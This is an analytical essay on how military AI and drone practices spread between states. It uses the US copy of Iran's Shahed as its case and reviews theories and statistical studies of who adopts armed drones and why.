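# How military uses of AI spread between states that watch each other fight

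## What counts as one state copying another's military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in intelligence data and to steer weapons onto them. When one state does this in a war, other states study the results, and some acquire something similar within a few years. Political scientists call the spread of a practice from state to state diffusion. How much of this diffusion is copying matters to anyone who hopes to limit such weapons. One state's decision to hold back might slow the others if they take up a weapon because they saw a rival use it, but it would have little effect on them if they would have built or bought the weapon anyway.

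US forces first used the LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) drone in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening strikes of a joint US-Israeli attack on Iran. According to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Defense News, 2026), LUCAS is a reverse-engineered Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to a distant target and explodes there.

The United States copied the airframe of its LUCAS drone from Iran, one of the plainest-looking cases of military copying. The copied airframe does not settle whether watching Iran's drone in use caused the United States to adopt its own. LUCAS costs about $35,000 and a Tomahawk cruise missile at least $2 million (Altman 2026, *LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Lauded As “Indispensable” By U.S. Admiral*). A military worried about its stock of munitions might have wanted a cheap long-range weapon even if Iran had never built one. The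 demonstration effect is the change in other states' adoption caused by a visible use in war. Here, it is the difference between what the United States did and what it would have done without Iran's example. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### Devices, practices and the AI in them

A practice is a way of using a technology in war, and it includes the software, crew, rules and tactics as well as a device such as LUCAS. According to *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment* in Inside Unmanned Systems, US engineers who took apart recovered Shaheds first produced a target drone, the FLM-136, to help improve defences against drones, at a time when US military interest in such weapons appeared limited. The United States had therefore copied the Iranian drone before it took up the Iranian practice of sending cheap drones on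 one-way flights against distant targets, which it did only when it formed a squadron for that purpose.

Arguments about the spread of military AI mostly concern three practices, and these contain very different amounts of AI.

Loitering munitions wait in the air over an area, then dive on a target and destroy themselves along with it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes the researchers Bode and Watts, who wrote that such weapons "blur the line between drone and missile". A one-way attack drone like the Shahed flies to a set place and explodes without waiting. Even specialists conflate the two. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), Horowitz and Kahn call LUCAS a "one-way attack loitering munition", though they also complain, rightly, that the word "drones" covers too many different weapons.

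The basic Shahed has little that could be called AI. TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* (2026) describes a weapon for fixed targets. The crew loads the targeting data before launch, and the drone navigates by satellite and by inertial sensors, which track its own motion. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition under which an AI system produces outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people set, learns from data and improves its own behaviour. An autopilot following stored coordinates does not meet that definition because it does not learn. LUCAS may come closer, since a US official told TWZ that its design allows "autonomous coordination" between drones in a swarm. Iran and Russia are both working on versions of the Shahed that can go after less predictable targets. The same airframe can therefore have no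 AI one year and a good deal of it a few years later. A chapter summary from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, records a general shift towards platforms with AI built in.

Autonomy in weapons is older than current AI, since some weapons have long selected their own targets within limits that people set in advance. Wood and colleagues cite the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for enemy radars, to make this point.

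Target-recommendation systems are the reverse case, with much AI and, at least officially, no autonomy. They combine sensor and intelligence data and propose targets for people to approve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes the US Maven Smart System as a combination of computer vision (software that recognises objects in images), other machine learning and data integration. Israel's Lavender ranks individual people by signs such as their phone contacts and changes of address, and its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the spread of such software between states is far harder to trace than the spread of drones, which can be recovered after they crash.

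The remaining practice is autonomous guidance, in which software steers a drone for part or all of its mission. In the most common form today, terminal guidance, an operator flies the drone most of the way and the software takes over for the last stretch, usually because jamming has cut the radio link. The software does use AI, but only to recognise a target in a camera image and keep the weapon pointed at it.

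### Five routes to the same weapon

A state emulates another when it adopts a practice because it saw the other state use it. Resende-Santos's book on emulation covers how Argentina, Brazil and Chile modelled their armies on European ones around the start of the twentieth century. Emulation is deliberate but seldom produces an exact copy, because the imitator keeps much of its old organisation and adds the foreign model to it.

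Two states can also end up with similar military AI because a third party sold to both. Supply push is when adoption rises because a seller begins to offer a system or markets it harder. SIPRI finds that states now produce and export missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, and names ongoing wars among the causes. This makes supply push hard to separate from copying, since a war that draws other states' attention to a weapon also increases its production.

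A state may get a practice from an ally. In August 2026 CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced a multinational force for one-way attack drones and began inviting regional partners to join (CENTCOM 2026). A partner that fields such drones through this force will have adopted them largely because the United States offered. An ally can also transfer know-how alone, some of which cannot be reverse-engineered from wreckage. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already have a network for exchanging knowledge. In a discussion of terrorism, they also note that people can learn things in war zones that they cannot learn from open sources, such as how to evade countermeasures and fit a technology into existing tactics.

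In parallel invention, states respond separately to the same technology or problem and arrive at similar solutions without needing any contact. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software can lock onto a fixed target without the operator in an emergency, and a Ukrainian "Last Mile" module that keeps a drone on target after it loses its link. The Ukrainian firms were responding to Russian jamming, while the South Korean maker was adding a fallback to a guided missile. The two systems do similar jobs, but that similarity doesn't suggest that either side was watching the other.

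Finally, a state can learn from its own fighting. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* describes Farrell and Terriff's distinction between innovation, adaptation (adjusting the means and methods an army already has) and emulation. Ukraine's terminal guidance software is an adaptation made during combat. Once other armies have seen it and want it too, they may copy it, which would be emulation.

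Some scholars would not call all of this diffusion. *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion* (2005) proposes using the word only for a process in which governments influence one another without coordinating, not whenever they end up with similar policies. Applying that definition requires knowing the cause, which is usually in dispute with weapons, so the looser sense of spread for any reason is safer.

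### Why likeness proves so little

Telling copied practices from independent ones is a problem well over a century old. Gilardi (2012), in *Interdependence*, traces it to Francis Galton's comment, on a comparison of customs across tribes, that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from a common source and would then be duplicates rather than independent cases. Social scientists still call it Galton's problem. It is just as easy to mistake independent choices for copying. Gilardi points out that policies can converge simply because different countries face similar problems.

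Friends can behave alike without copying each other, and so can states. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives two reasons this happens among people. Similar people tend to form ties (homophily), and people who share ties also share surroundings that affect them all. Likewise, states that watch each other closely are often rivals with similar budgets and fears, and cheap cameras, chips and satellite navigation reached nearly every army at about the same time. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that, in general, imitation, prior similarity and the effects of each party's own traits cannot be told apart by observation without strong assumptions. Gilardi cites work that found apparent contagion even in acne, height and headaches.

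However, he is less pessimistic about states than about friends. Some ties between states, such as shared borders, do not arise from similar policies, so he expects prior similarity to cause fewer problems there. Unlike most friendships, states also leave archives, contracts and wreckage.

### Four tests

None of the four tests below can establish emulation alone. Together they can make it much more or much less likely.

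Timing can rule out copying, because adoption that began before an event cannot be a response to it. But the event and the starting date are hard to choose. Horowitz and Kahn treat the LUCAS drone as a sign that the Pentagon had absorbed lessons from Ukraine, where Russia fires its own version of the Shahed, and say it took eighteen months to pass through the acquisition system. Counting back from either its arrival in the Middle East in late 2025 or its first combat use puts the start around the middle of 2024, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. If the count starts instead at the Defense Secretary's order to speed up cheap drones, the first squadron took four months, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). Both intervals fit emulation, but they would also fit if the Pentagon had simply wanted cheaper weapons than its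 missiles.

Officials sometimes say outright that they copied. "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told reporters about the Iranian Shahed drone, as Altman recorded. But Cooper was speaking during a war with Iran, and the line was also a taunt. Officials also have reasons to invoke a foreign war when they want a budget, and to keep quiet about imitation when it embarrasses them. Evidence from closer to the decision is more reliable. Gilardi reviews research on pension reform in which a crucial step towards Bolivia's adoption of the Chilean model was a speech by the model's architect that a senior Bolivian budget official attended. The military equivalent would be a liaison visit, or a requirements document that cites a particular battle.

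**Design traces.** The best trace is a detail that makes sense only in the original. Gilardi recounts how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and blacklisted Venezuela itself. An airframe can also show its origin, and LUCAS plainly does. But a trace shows where a design came from, not why a state copied it. TWZ points out that the Shahed itself grew out of an Israeli concept with German roots, so the United States was copying Iran directly and Israel indirectly. A state may also copy only part of a weapon. FlightGlobal describes LUCAS as a reverse-engineered Shahed with advanced autonomous features, and those additions may owe nothing to Iran. Outsiders rarely see target-recommendation software, so they can find hardly any traces of copying in it.

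**States that watched and did not adopt.** If every army saw the same war and only some changed, the war alone cannot explain the change. Accounts of military copying skip the comparison between adopters and non-adopters more often than any other test, because states that did nothing rarely make the news. A state that did not adopt may still have been impressed but lacked adoption capacity, meaning the money and the ability to reorganise that the practice demands. Capacity also affects how closely a state copies. In the pension research, Bolivia and El Salvador, which had few experts, imported most of the Chilean scheme, while Costa Rica, which had many, reworked it. Videos of a modern war also reach every general staff, so no unexposed state is left to serve as a clean comparison. States do differ in how threatened they feel and how close their contacts are with the armies doing the fighting.

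| Route | What the dates should look like | What else should turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Work starts after the event, sooner in states with a close view of it | Planning papers that cite the war; borrowed details with no local purpose |
| Purchase from an active seller | Orders bunch after the seller enters the market or cuts its price | Identical models, including in states with little interest in the war |
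| Transfer by an ally | Adoption follows an agreement | The ally's trainers, standards and software |
| Parallel invention | Work starts before the event, or at about the same time in states without contact | Different designs for the same job |
| Learning from own combat | Change follows the state's own losses | Improvised fixes at the front that the ministry later takes over |

Real cases will usually match more than one row, so it makes sense to ask how much each route contributed and whether the state would have moved as fast, or at all, without the other state's example.

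### From announcement to use

Judging whether one state has copied another depends on knowing when it adopted the system, but reports routinely blur four different outcomes. A government can announce a system, buy it, field it (give it to trained crews who are ready to operate it) or use it in war, and these do not always happen in that order. The United States had a LUCAS drone squadron in the Middle East by December 2025 and fired the drones in February 2026, but large-scale production was still a plan in mid-March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn could not establish how many LUCAS drones the country was able to build, and put US spending on fielding cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers at under 0.5 per cent of the defence budget. A state can use a system in war with a small unit and a few launches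 while most of its forces have changed nothing.

Different parts of one military can also be at different stages. In October 2026, more than seven months after the first combat launches, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) described a still-developing vision of Army units firing such drones at warships and other targets. The multinational force that CENTCOM announced in August was at an even earlier stage, because the partners had yet to join. If we counted announcements, we would credit several Middle Eastern states with a practice that none of them had taken up through that force. Counting combat use instead would miss any state that bought the drones to deter a neighbour and never had to launch one.

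## Why states copy: the competing theories and what each predicts

A Middle Eastern state that accepts CENTCOM's invitation to field one-way attack drones might do so because it fears Iran, because it finds the drones cheap and easy to try, or because it thinks a modern army ought to have them. Scholars have built theories around each of these motives, and others around which states can manage the change. Most of this work predates military AI, so applying it takes some inference.

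### Copying whoever wins

Kenneth Waltz gave the classic account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains what states do by the pressure they put on one another in a world with no government above them. He compared states to firms. A firm that ignores a competitor's cheaper method loses customers and may go under, and a state that ignores a neighbour's better way of fighting may lose territory or its independence. States therefore adopt the winner's methods without needing to be persuaded, and "competition produces a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". Waltz's example was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 led the main continental powers and Japan to copy the staff system. Britain and the United States did not,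 which Waltz took as a sign that they stood outside the immediate competition.

We should therefore expect states to copy when they face danger. Resende-Santos used archives to test that idea on his three South American cases. *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* (Resende-Santos 2007) describes how Chile imported the whole Prussian system, including its weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff, and so set a standard that its neighbours had to meet.

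In a book review reposted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), the historian Andrew Kirkendall traced why Chile and Argentina copied the Prussian army. Prussia became the model after it defeated the much-admired French in 1870–71. Chile then beat Bolivia and Peru, but the fighting showed how badly its forces needed reform, and the territory it won made its neighbours more hostile. It began to reform before that war was over because it expected a war with Argentina. Argentina followed once an economic boom gave it the money, although many Argentines distrusted Germany for its ties to Chile. Argentina is the most persuasive case for Waltz's side, since a state that copies a model it associates with its enemy is probably not doing so out of admiration.

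Brazil had the same neighbours and moved last. Its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was, but civilians distrusted the military, and the state governments were strong enough to block compulsory service. In 1919 Brazil finally hired a training mission from France, which had just won a war against Germany.

Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, treats delays like Brazil's as a general problem for Waltz's theory. The theory implies that states will copy the leading powers or risk elimination, yet they often copy late, partially or not at all. Taliaferro argues that danger gives a state the incentive to copy or to innovate, but its response depends on how well its government can extract resources from society. Danger can then explain prompt copying and weak government can explain slow copying, so testing the argument requires a measure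 of state strength that is not inferred from how fast the state copied.

The LUCAS drone poses another problem for Waltz's theory. He wrote that contending states imitate the country of "greatest capability and ingenuity", but here the strongest military power copied a much weaker one. A neorealist could reply that Russia had used the Shahed successfully in Ukraine, and that states imitate success whoever achieves it. But observers have to judge which part of a war effort succeeded. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, drew the realist lesson from Ukraine that large, capable armies matter and that defenders keep an advantage. An army that accepted this lesson might well buy shells and dig trenches before spending on software.

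Danger can also come from within a state. *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) notes that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones, which let a regime use force at home without relying on large numbers of loyal soldiers.

### Why some practices are easier to copy

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the American rural sociologist Everett Rogers, drew together hundreds of studies of how new things spread. Many of them were modelled on Ryan and Gross's 1943 study of hybrid seed corn in Iowa. Adoption there took more than ten years, and most farmers at first planted only part of their land with the new seed. They tended to hear of it from salesmen, but neighbours did more to convince them. An army may likewise learn of a drone from its seller but be persuaded to buy it by another army's experience.

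Rogers argued that people judge an innovation by five perceived attributes. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what they already have. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, habits and equipment. Complexity, the only one that slows adoption, is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is whether they can test it on a small scale first, and observability is whether they can see others' results.

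A drone of the Shahed type scores well on nearly all of these. It is far cheaper than a cruise missile. Its crew prepares it much as a missile crew would, so it fits existing strike planning and takes little training. An army can buy a few dozen and test them on a range. Other states can also watch videos of the power stations it has set on fire, and engineers can take apart its wreckage.

Target-recommendation software scores unevenly. It is meant to produce more targets in less time, but this is a large advantage only if the targets are sound, and armies need much longer to find out whether they are. The software fits badly into armies that keep their sensor data in separate, incompatible systems, and it shifts intelligence officers from finding targets to checking them. It is fairly easy to try, because an army can run it on old imagery before relying on it in a war.

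Targeting software differs from a drone most in how easily others can observe it. Foreign officers who watch a war can see the strikes, but they cannot see whether software, extra analysts or looser rules of engagement produced them. Rogers noted that innovations consisting mainly of knowledge, with little equipment to look at, are harder to observe and usually spread more slowly. An army copying another's targeting software therefore works mostly from descriptions, such as a vendor's presentation, an ally's briefing or a newspaper investigation, though joint exercises give a closer view. If Rogers was right, such software should spread much more through alliances and sales contacts than from a battlefield to distant onlookers, and one state's use of it in war should have a smaller demonstration effect than its use of a drone.

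Rogers called the main weakness of his field pro-innovation bias. Researchers tended to assume that an innovation was good and that everyone ought to adopt it, so they studied successes and treated those who declined as laggards, when declining may have been the sensible choice. The theory is also harder to apply to war, because Iowa's hybrid corn grew just as well when the neighbours planted it too, while a weapon loses value as enemies acquire it and learn to jam it or shoot it down. Rogers's theory allows for this, since adopters may revise their view of an innovation's relative advantage at any time, but it gives no way to predict when they will.

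### What a state can afford and reorganise

Many states want an innovation, but few manage to adopt it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains this gap by adoption capacity, which combines money and the ability to reorganise. Horowitz calls the financial part financial intensity. It depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology has commercial uses or only military ones. Organisational capital is the ability to reorganise. A practice uses up more of it when it disrupts what a military regards as its main job or threatens people of high standing, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz summarises the theory in *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank.

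The balance between an innovation's financial cost and the organizational change it requires affects who gains. If an innovation is expensive but leaves routines alone, rich states adopt it and pull further ahead. When a cheap innovation requires upheaval, established powers struggle to change the habits that made them good at the old way of fighting, and more adaptable forces gain the advantage. Horowitz's example is blitzkrieg and the fall of France in 1940.

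Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and used the aircraft carrier to warn that the first state to have a technology may not be the one that learns to use it best. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918. But it was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw the carrier's aircraft as spotters for them. The Japanese and US navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare.

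Horowitz sees AI as more like electricity than a missile, because it can go into almost anything. Project Maven, a US programme, began by analysing drone video, which is much the same task as tagging holiday photographs. If military AI keeps borrowing from civilian AI, it should spread quickly, and early adopters will not keep their lead for long. If the useful versions depend on military research, or on computing power that only the richest states can buy, early adopters will keep their lead. Terminal guidance runs on cheap commercial cameras and chips, so it should spread fast. The spread of target-recommendation software is harder to predict, because commercial firms can supply the models, but the system also needs an army's own classified sensor feeds and people who know how to use them.

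In 2010 Horowitz told CNAS that US forces might struggle to change if an innovation undercut the carriers, fighters and bombers on which they had built their expertise. The LUCAS drone so far fits that warning. Its airframe was simple and the program needed little money, yet US forces took about three years to field a drone of this kind after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine.

Scholars have disputed one of the theory's tests in particular, the spread of suicide bombing among armed groups. Horowitz found that groups adopted it more readily if they were young and had no settled routines, or if they had ties to Hezbollah or other groups that already used it. Gilli and Gilli reexamined the case in *The spread of military innovations*, corrected what they saw as problems in the research design, and found that it no longer supported the theory. They put more weight on the tactical incentive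 to get around a technologically superior enemy. Horowitz published a reply in January 2015, and Gilli and Gilli answered him in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

The objection matters less if adoption capacity explains only which states could take up a practice, and something else, such as fear or ambition, explains which of them will. This reading fits Horowitz's 2010 interview, in which he said that money and organisation shape "the realm of the possible" and accepted that other factors also influenced which groups adopted.

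Gilli and Gilli are more pessimistic about imitators. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) separates the platform challenge from the adoption challenge. The platform challenge is designing and manufacturing the weapon, which takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a state cannot easily borrow from other fields. The adoption challenge is providing the organisation and infrastructure that the weapon needs once it exists. Bayer's student thesis, *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI* (2023), explains that the difficulty depends on where a state starts. A state that already has suitable units and networks only has to adapt them, while others have to build everything from nothing. Gilli and Gilli tested the argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and combat drones, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt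 them.

*Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) retells the French story. From the late 1990s, the French government funded several attempts, with Israeli and European partners, to imitate US and Israeli long-range surveillance drones. All of them failed, and in 2013 France decided to buy the American Reaper instead. Buying drones gets a state past the platform challenge but leaves most of the adoption challenge. The article compares counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at its railway network. Iraq had armed drones, but its air force killed Iraqi soldiers by mistake in its first strike with them.

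Later events have weakened parts of this argument. Gilli and Gilli pointed out in 2016 that Turkey had failed to build its own equivalent of the Predator, an older US armed drone, but within a few years Turkey was exporting armed drones. The catalogue by Bode and Watts shows that manufacturers in many countries now make loitering munitions, one of Gilli and Gilli's difficult cases. Cheap one-way drones also avoid much of the burden Gilli and Gilli described, because they don't need a satellite link to a distant pilot or the ability to return.

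Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that air warfare is still a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones have become part of this contest without overturning it. This is a good answer to people who think drones have transformed war, but it does less to explain why so many states managed to get them. The 2016 argument had accepted that drones of various kinds would keep spreading, so the remaining dispute is over how many of the states that have them can use them well enough to matter.

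### Looking like a modern army

Organisations often become more alike without getting better at their work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attribute this to three pressures, all of which act on armies. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. An ally, for example, can make compatible software a condition of working together. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy an apparently successful model when nobody is sure what works, so a ministry with little idea of what to do with AI can set up an office that resembles the Pentagon's. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share a training and carry it from one employer to the next. Officers who attended the same staff colleges come home with similar ideas of what a competent force looks like.

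Rogers expected people to adopt slowly when they cannot see results. DiMaggio and Powell's theory of mimetic pressure, by contrast, predicts that organisations imitate more when they cannot tell which methods work, and that they model themselves on whoever seems successful. Targeting software is a good place to compare the two theories because its results are hard to see. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, states will rush to acquire software with the same name as the American or Israeli system, and many of them will do little with it.

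Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman applied this reasoning to weapons in *Status, Norms, and the Proliferation of Conventional Weapons* (1996). They argued that states acquire advanced arms partly because a modern state is supposed to have them, just as it is supposed to have a flag and a national airline. The effect should be strongest for conspicuous weapons such as supersonic jets and weak for plain equipment. *The Security imaginary*, written when more and more countries were adopting the US model of defence transformation, gives culture a larger role. It argues that a society's shared ideas about security help explain why it adopts a foreign military model, and that the model in turn reshapes those ideas.

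One objection to the status account is that war punishes armies that exist for show. Defenders of the account can answer that most armies rarely fight, so a showpiece may go untested for decades. LUCAS also fits the account poorly, since the United States gains no prestige from flying an Iranian design. The account best explains why states that face no serious enemy still buy advanced weapons, which is what Waltz's theory explains worst.

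Norms can also turn states against a weapon. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) describes a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept a new standard. After a tipping point of roughly a third of states, others follow quickly, to gain legitimacy and the esteem of their peers or to avoid standing out. Eventually people take the standard for granted. The paper's example of the tipping point is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported by May 1997 and more than 120 signed that December.

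A critic can object that Finnemore and Sikkink drew their threshold of a third of states from norms that succeeded, so it is a poor guide to norms that stalled. They did allow that a norm also needs "critical states", those whose absence would defeat its purpose, such as major landmine producers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, which is consistent with Waltz's theory.

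Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that norms about weapons can arise from what militaries do, without a campaign or public debate. An armed force automates a function for a narrow reason, for instance because incoming missiles arrive too fast for an operator to track. Designers and operators then settle into a routine in which the person does less, perhaps only watching a screen and pressing a button to confirm. Other forces buy or build similar systems and adopt the same routine. By the time diplomats discuss how much human control a weapon should have, the routine already looks normal, and governments can point to it as acceptable.

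In this case, a standard for the operator's job spreads, and it can come with a product without the buyer thinking about it. Such a norm is hard to tell from a habit, since soldiers may follow a routine for years without believing that it is right. A defender of the argument would have to show that governments cite existing systems as justification when they debate new ones. On this view, a promise of restraint would achieve little if operators' daily work stayed the same.

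### Where the theories disagree

Many adoptions will fit several of these theories, so the most useful cases are those where the theories conflict. If a state with no serious enemy buys a system as soon as a new seller appears, that supports the status account. If that system fails publicly and armies drop it even though the leading powers keep it, the evidence favours both competition and Rogers. The table lists the predictions, some of which extend the theories to events their originators did not discuss.

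| | Competition (Waltz, Resende-Santos) | Attributes (Rogers) | Capacity (Horowitz, Gilli and Gilli) | Status and imitation (DiMaggio and Powell, Eyre and Suchman) | Norms (Finnemore and Sikkink, Bode and Huelss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts first | States most threatened by the user or by a neighbour | States that can see the results closely and try the system cheaply | Rich states if it is expensive, flexible forces if it is disruptive | States that depend on the model country or want its recognition | States that already run similar systems |
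| Form or function | Function, often the whole practice | Visible parts first, then local changes | Function where capacity is high, the bare device elsewhere | Form, with little change in how the force fights | The operator's routine, often without notice |
| A failed demonstration | Interest drops and moves to whatever won | Adoption slows, more for drones than for software | Little effect on states that blame the user's lack of skill | Little effect while leading armies keep the system | Little effect unless it sets off a public debate about limits |
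| A new seller | Faster adoption, mainly by threatened states | Faster adoption, especially if small orders are possible | Many more owners, fewer competent users | Purchases even by states without enemies, if the product carries prestige | The seller's default settings for human control spread |
| A rival's restraint | Less pressure to copy, but a temptation to get ahead | Slower adoption, if nobody else is using the system visibly | Almost none, because costs and skills stay the same | Slower adoption, if the rival is a state that others look up to | Large if critical states join in, small if only official policy changes |

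## Statistical studies of which states acquire drones

Theories of copying differ on whether the first states to adopt a technology will be frightened, rich or eager for recognition. Case histories are a poor way to choose between these theories, because a historian who looks for a frightened buyer will find one. Political scientists have therefore compiled data on many countries and looked for traits associated with acquiring drones. Michael Horowitz, who devised the theory of adoption capacity, wrote both of the main studies with Matthew Fuhrmann, and the later one also with Joshua Schwartz.

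### Threat, technology and type of government

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, built the first systematic dataset on the spread of uncrewed aircraft and used it to study whether states get drones because they want them or because they are able to. Studies of this kind usually treat each country in each year as one observation. They estimate how a country's chance of adopting drones in a given year varies with a trait such as its exposure to terrorism, holding its wealth and other traits constant. A trait is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce so strong a link with adoption. Its effect may still be small, and it may stand in for an unmeasured factor.

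States that faced terrorism or a territorial dispute were more likely to seek drones. Waltz would expect this, but it is weak evidence of copying, because a government fighting insurgents might want an armed aircraft that can circle for a day whether or not anyone else had used one. Such governments also had the most reason to study the American drone campaigns, so their interest is consistent with both copying and independent need.

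Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022), in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. If drones do reduce attacks, states that own them will look safer than they felt when they decided to buy, and a study that ignored the order of events would understate the effect of threat on acquisition.

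Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated drones, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that such aircraft are hard to build. We expect the link to weaken as more countries sell finished aircraft to anyone who can pay. The Maldives, for example, now flies armed Turkish drones on maritime patrols.

Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggested that each had its own incentives. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued in 2016 that autocrats may want drones for control at home. Democracies may want them because no pilot is at risk. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century*, a handbook chapter, gives this as a reason why democracies in particular become more willing to strike suspected militants.

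### What changed when China began to sell

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied only armed drones, from 1994 to 2019. They examined both whether a country pursued armed drones and whether it obtained them. Pursuit is better evidence of what a government wanted, because obtaining a drone also depends on whether the country could build one or find a willing seller.

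From 1994 to 2010, regime type had no significant effect on whether states pursued or obtained armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue them and to obtain them. The researchers attribute the change to China becoming an exporter.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) argue in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, published in Foreign Affairs, that China removed an obstacle that had mainly held back non-democracies. They counted only three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. Many autocrats may already have wanted armed drones, but data on acquisitions would not show this if no one would sell to them. China then offered drones with few conditions on their use, while the United States, bound by export limits, sold armed ones only to France. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, said one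 of China's advantages as a seller was that it does not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies". The new supply can also explain why more states pursued armed drones, since a government has little reason to start a programme for a weapon it can neither build nor buy.

According to Majalla's reprint of the Foreign Affairs article, 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought them from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

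That is a large effect, but it comes from few cases, so its direction is much more reliable than its size. France and China's two other customers were democracies, so there were at least three democratic buyers. If there were only three, one fewer would have raised the ratio from about eight to about twelve, and one more would have cut it to about six.

The finding need not contradict the 2017 study, which found that mixed regimes and autocracies behaved differently. A comparison between democracies and all other states groups eager autocracies with reluctant mixed regimes, whose differences from democracies could cancel out. The 2017 study also could not have covered the last few years in which China was selling drones.

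A stronger objection is that several governments had urgent military reasons to buy drones just as China became willing to sell them. Iraq used a Chinese drone for its first drone strike, against the Islamic State in December 2015. Nigeria used Chinese drones against Boko Haram, and Saudi Arabia sent its own to a base near Yemen. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that threats such as terrorism were not the only cause, but it is hard to control fully for a run of regional wars in an analysis with 18 new owners.

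Turkey's exports offer a partial test of the supply explanation. If non-democracies moved ahead because the main seller suited them, a seller willing to supply both kinds of government should narrow the gap. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list kept by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, shows that 24 countries have gained their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021. The list covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are reusable aircraft. The 24 countries include Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania as well as Mali, Burkina Faso and Turkmenistan. This is roughly what the supply explanation predicts, but the 2022 analysis would have to be extended past 2019 to show whether the eightfold gap has closed.

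The 2022 study also found that status-seeking states were more likely to pursue armed drones. This is the closest either study comes to a finding about copying, because a government learns which weapons bring prestige by looking at the states it admires. But it may copy little more than owning the weapon. Drone Wars UK suggests that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought their drones for prestige. Turkmenistan showed three of them in a parade in 2021 and again in 2022, and it is unclear whether they work. Kyrgyzstan is a less obvious example of buying for prestige, since violence broke out on its border in September 2022, the day after its president attended the opening of a drone base.

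### Why an S-shaped curve does not prove copying

Another way to look for copying is to study how the total number of adopters grew, regardless of who they were. When researchers plot the number of adopters of an innovation over time, they often get an S-shaped curve that starts out flat, steepens and then levels off. The curve can look like evidence of imitation, with a few pioneers, then a crowd that follows them, then a handful of holdouts.

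The spread of armed drones may follow a curve like this. Three countries had them before 2011. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) listed 26 owners of reusable armed drones in May 2022, and its *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) listed 48 in March 2025. By November 2026 the group's list had 54 names. The list grew by about eight owners a year between the first two counts and by about four a year since. Some of the slowdown reflects undelivered orders, because Canada and Denmark have ordered American drones that the manufacturer expects to start delivering in 2028.

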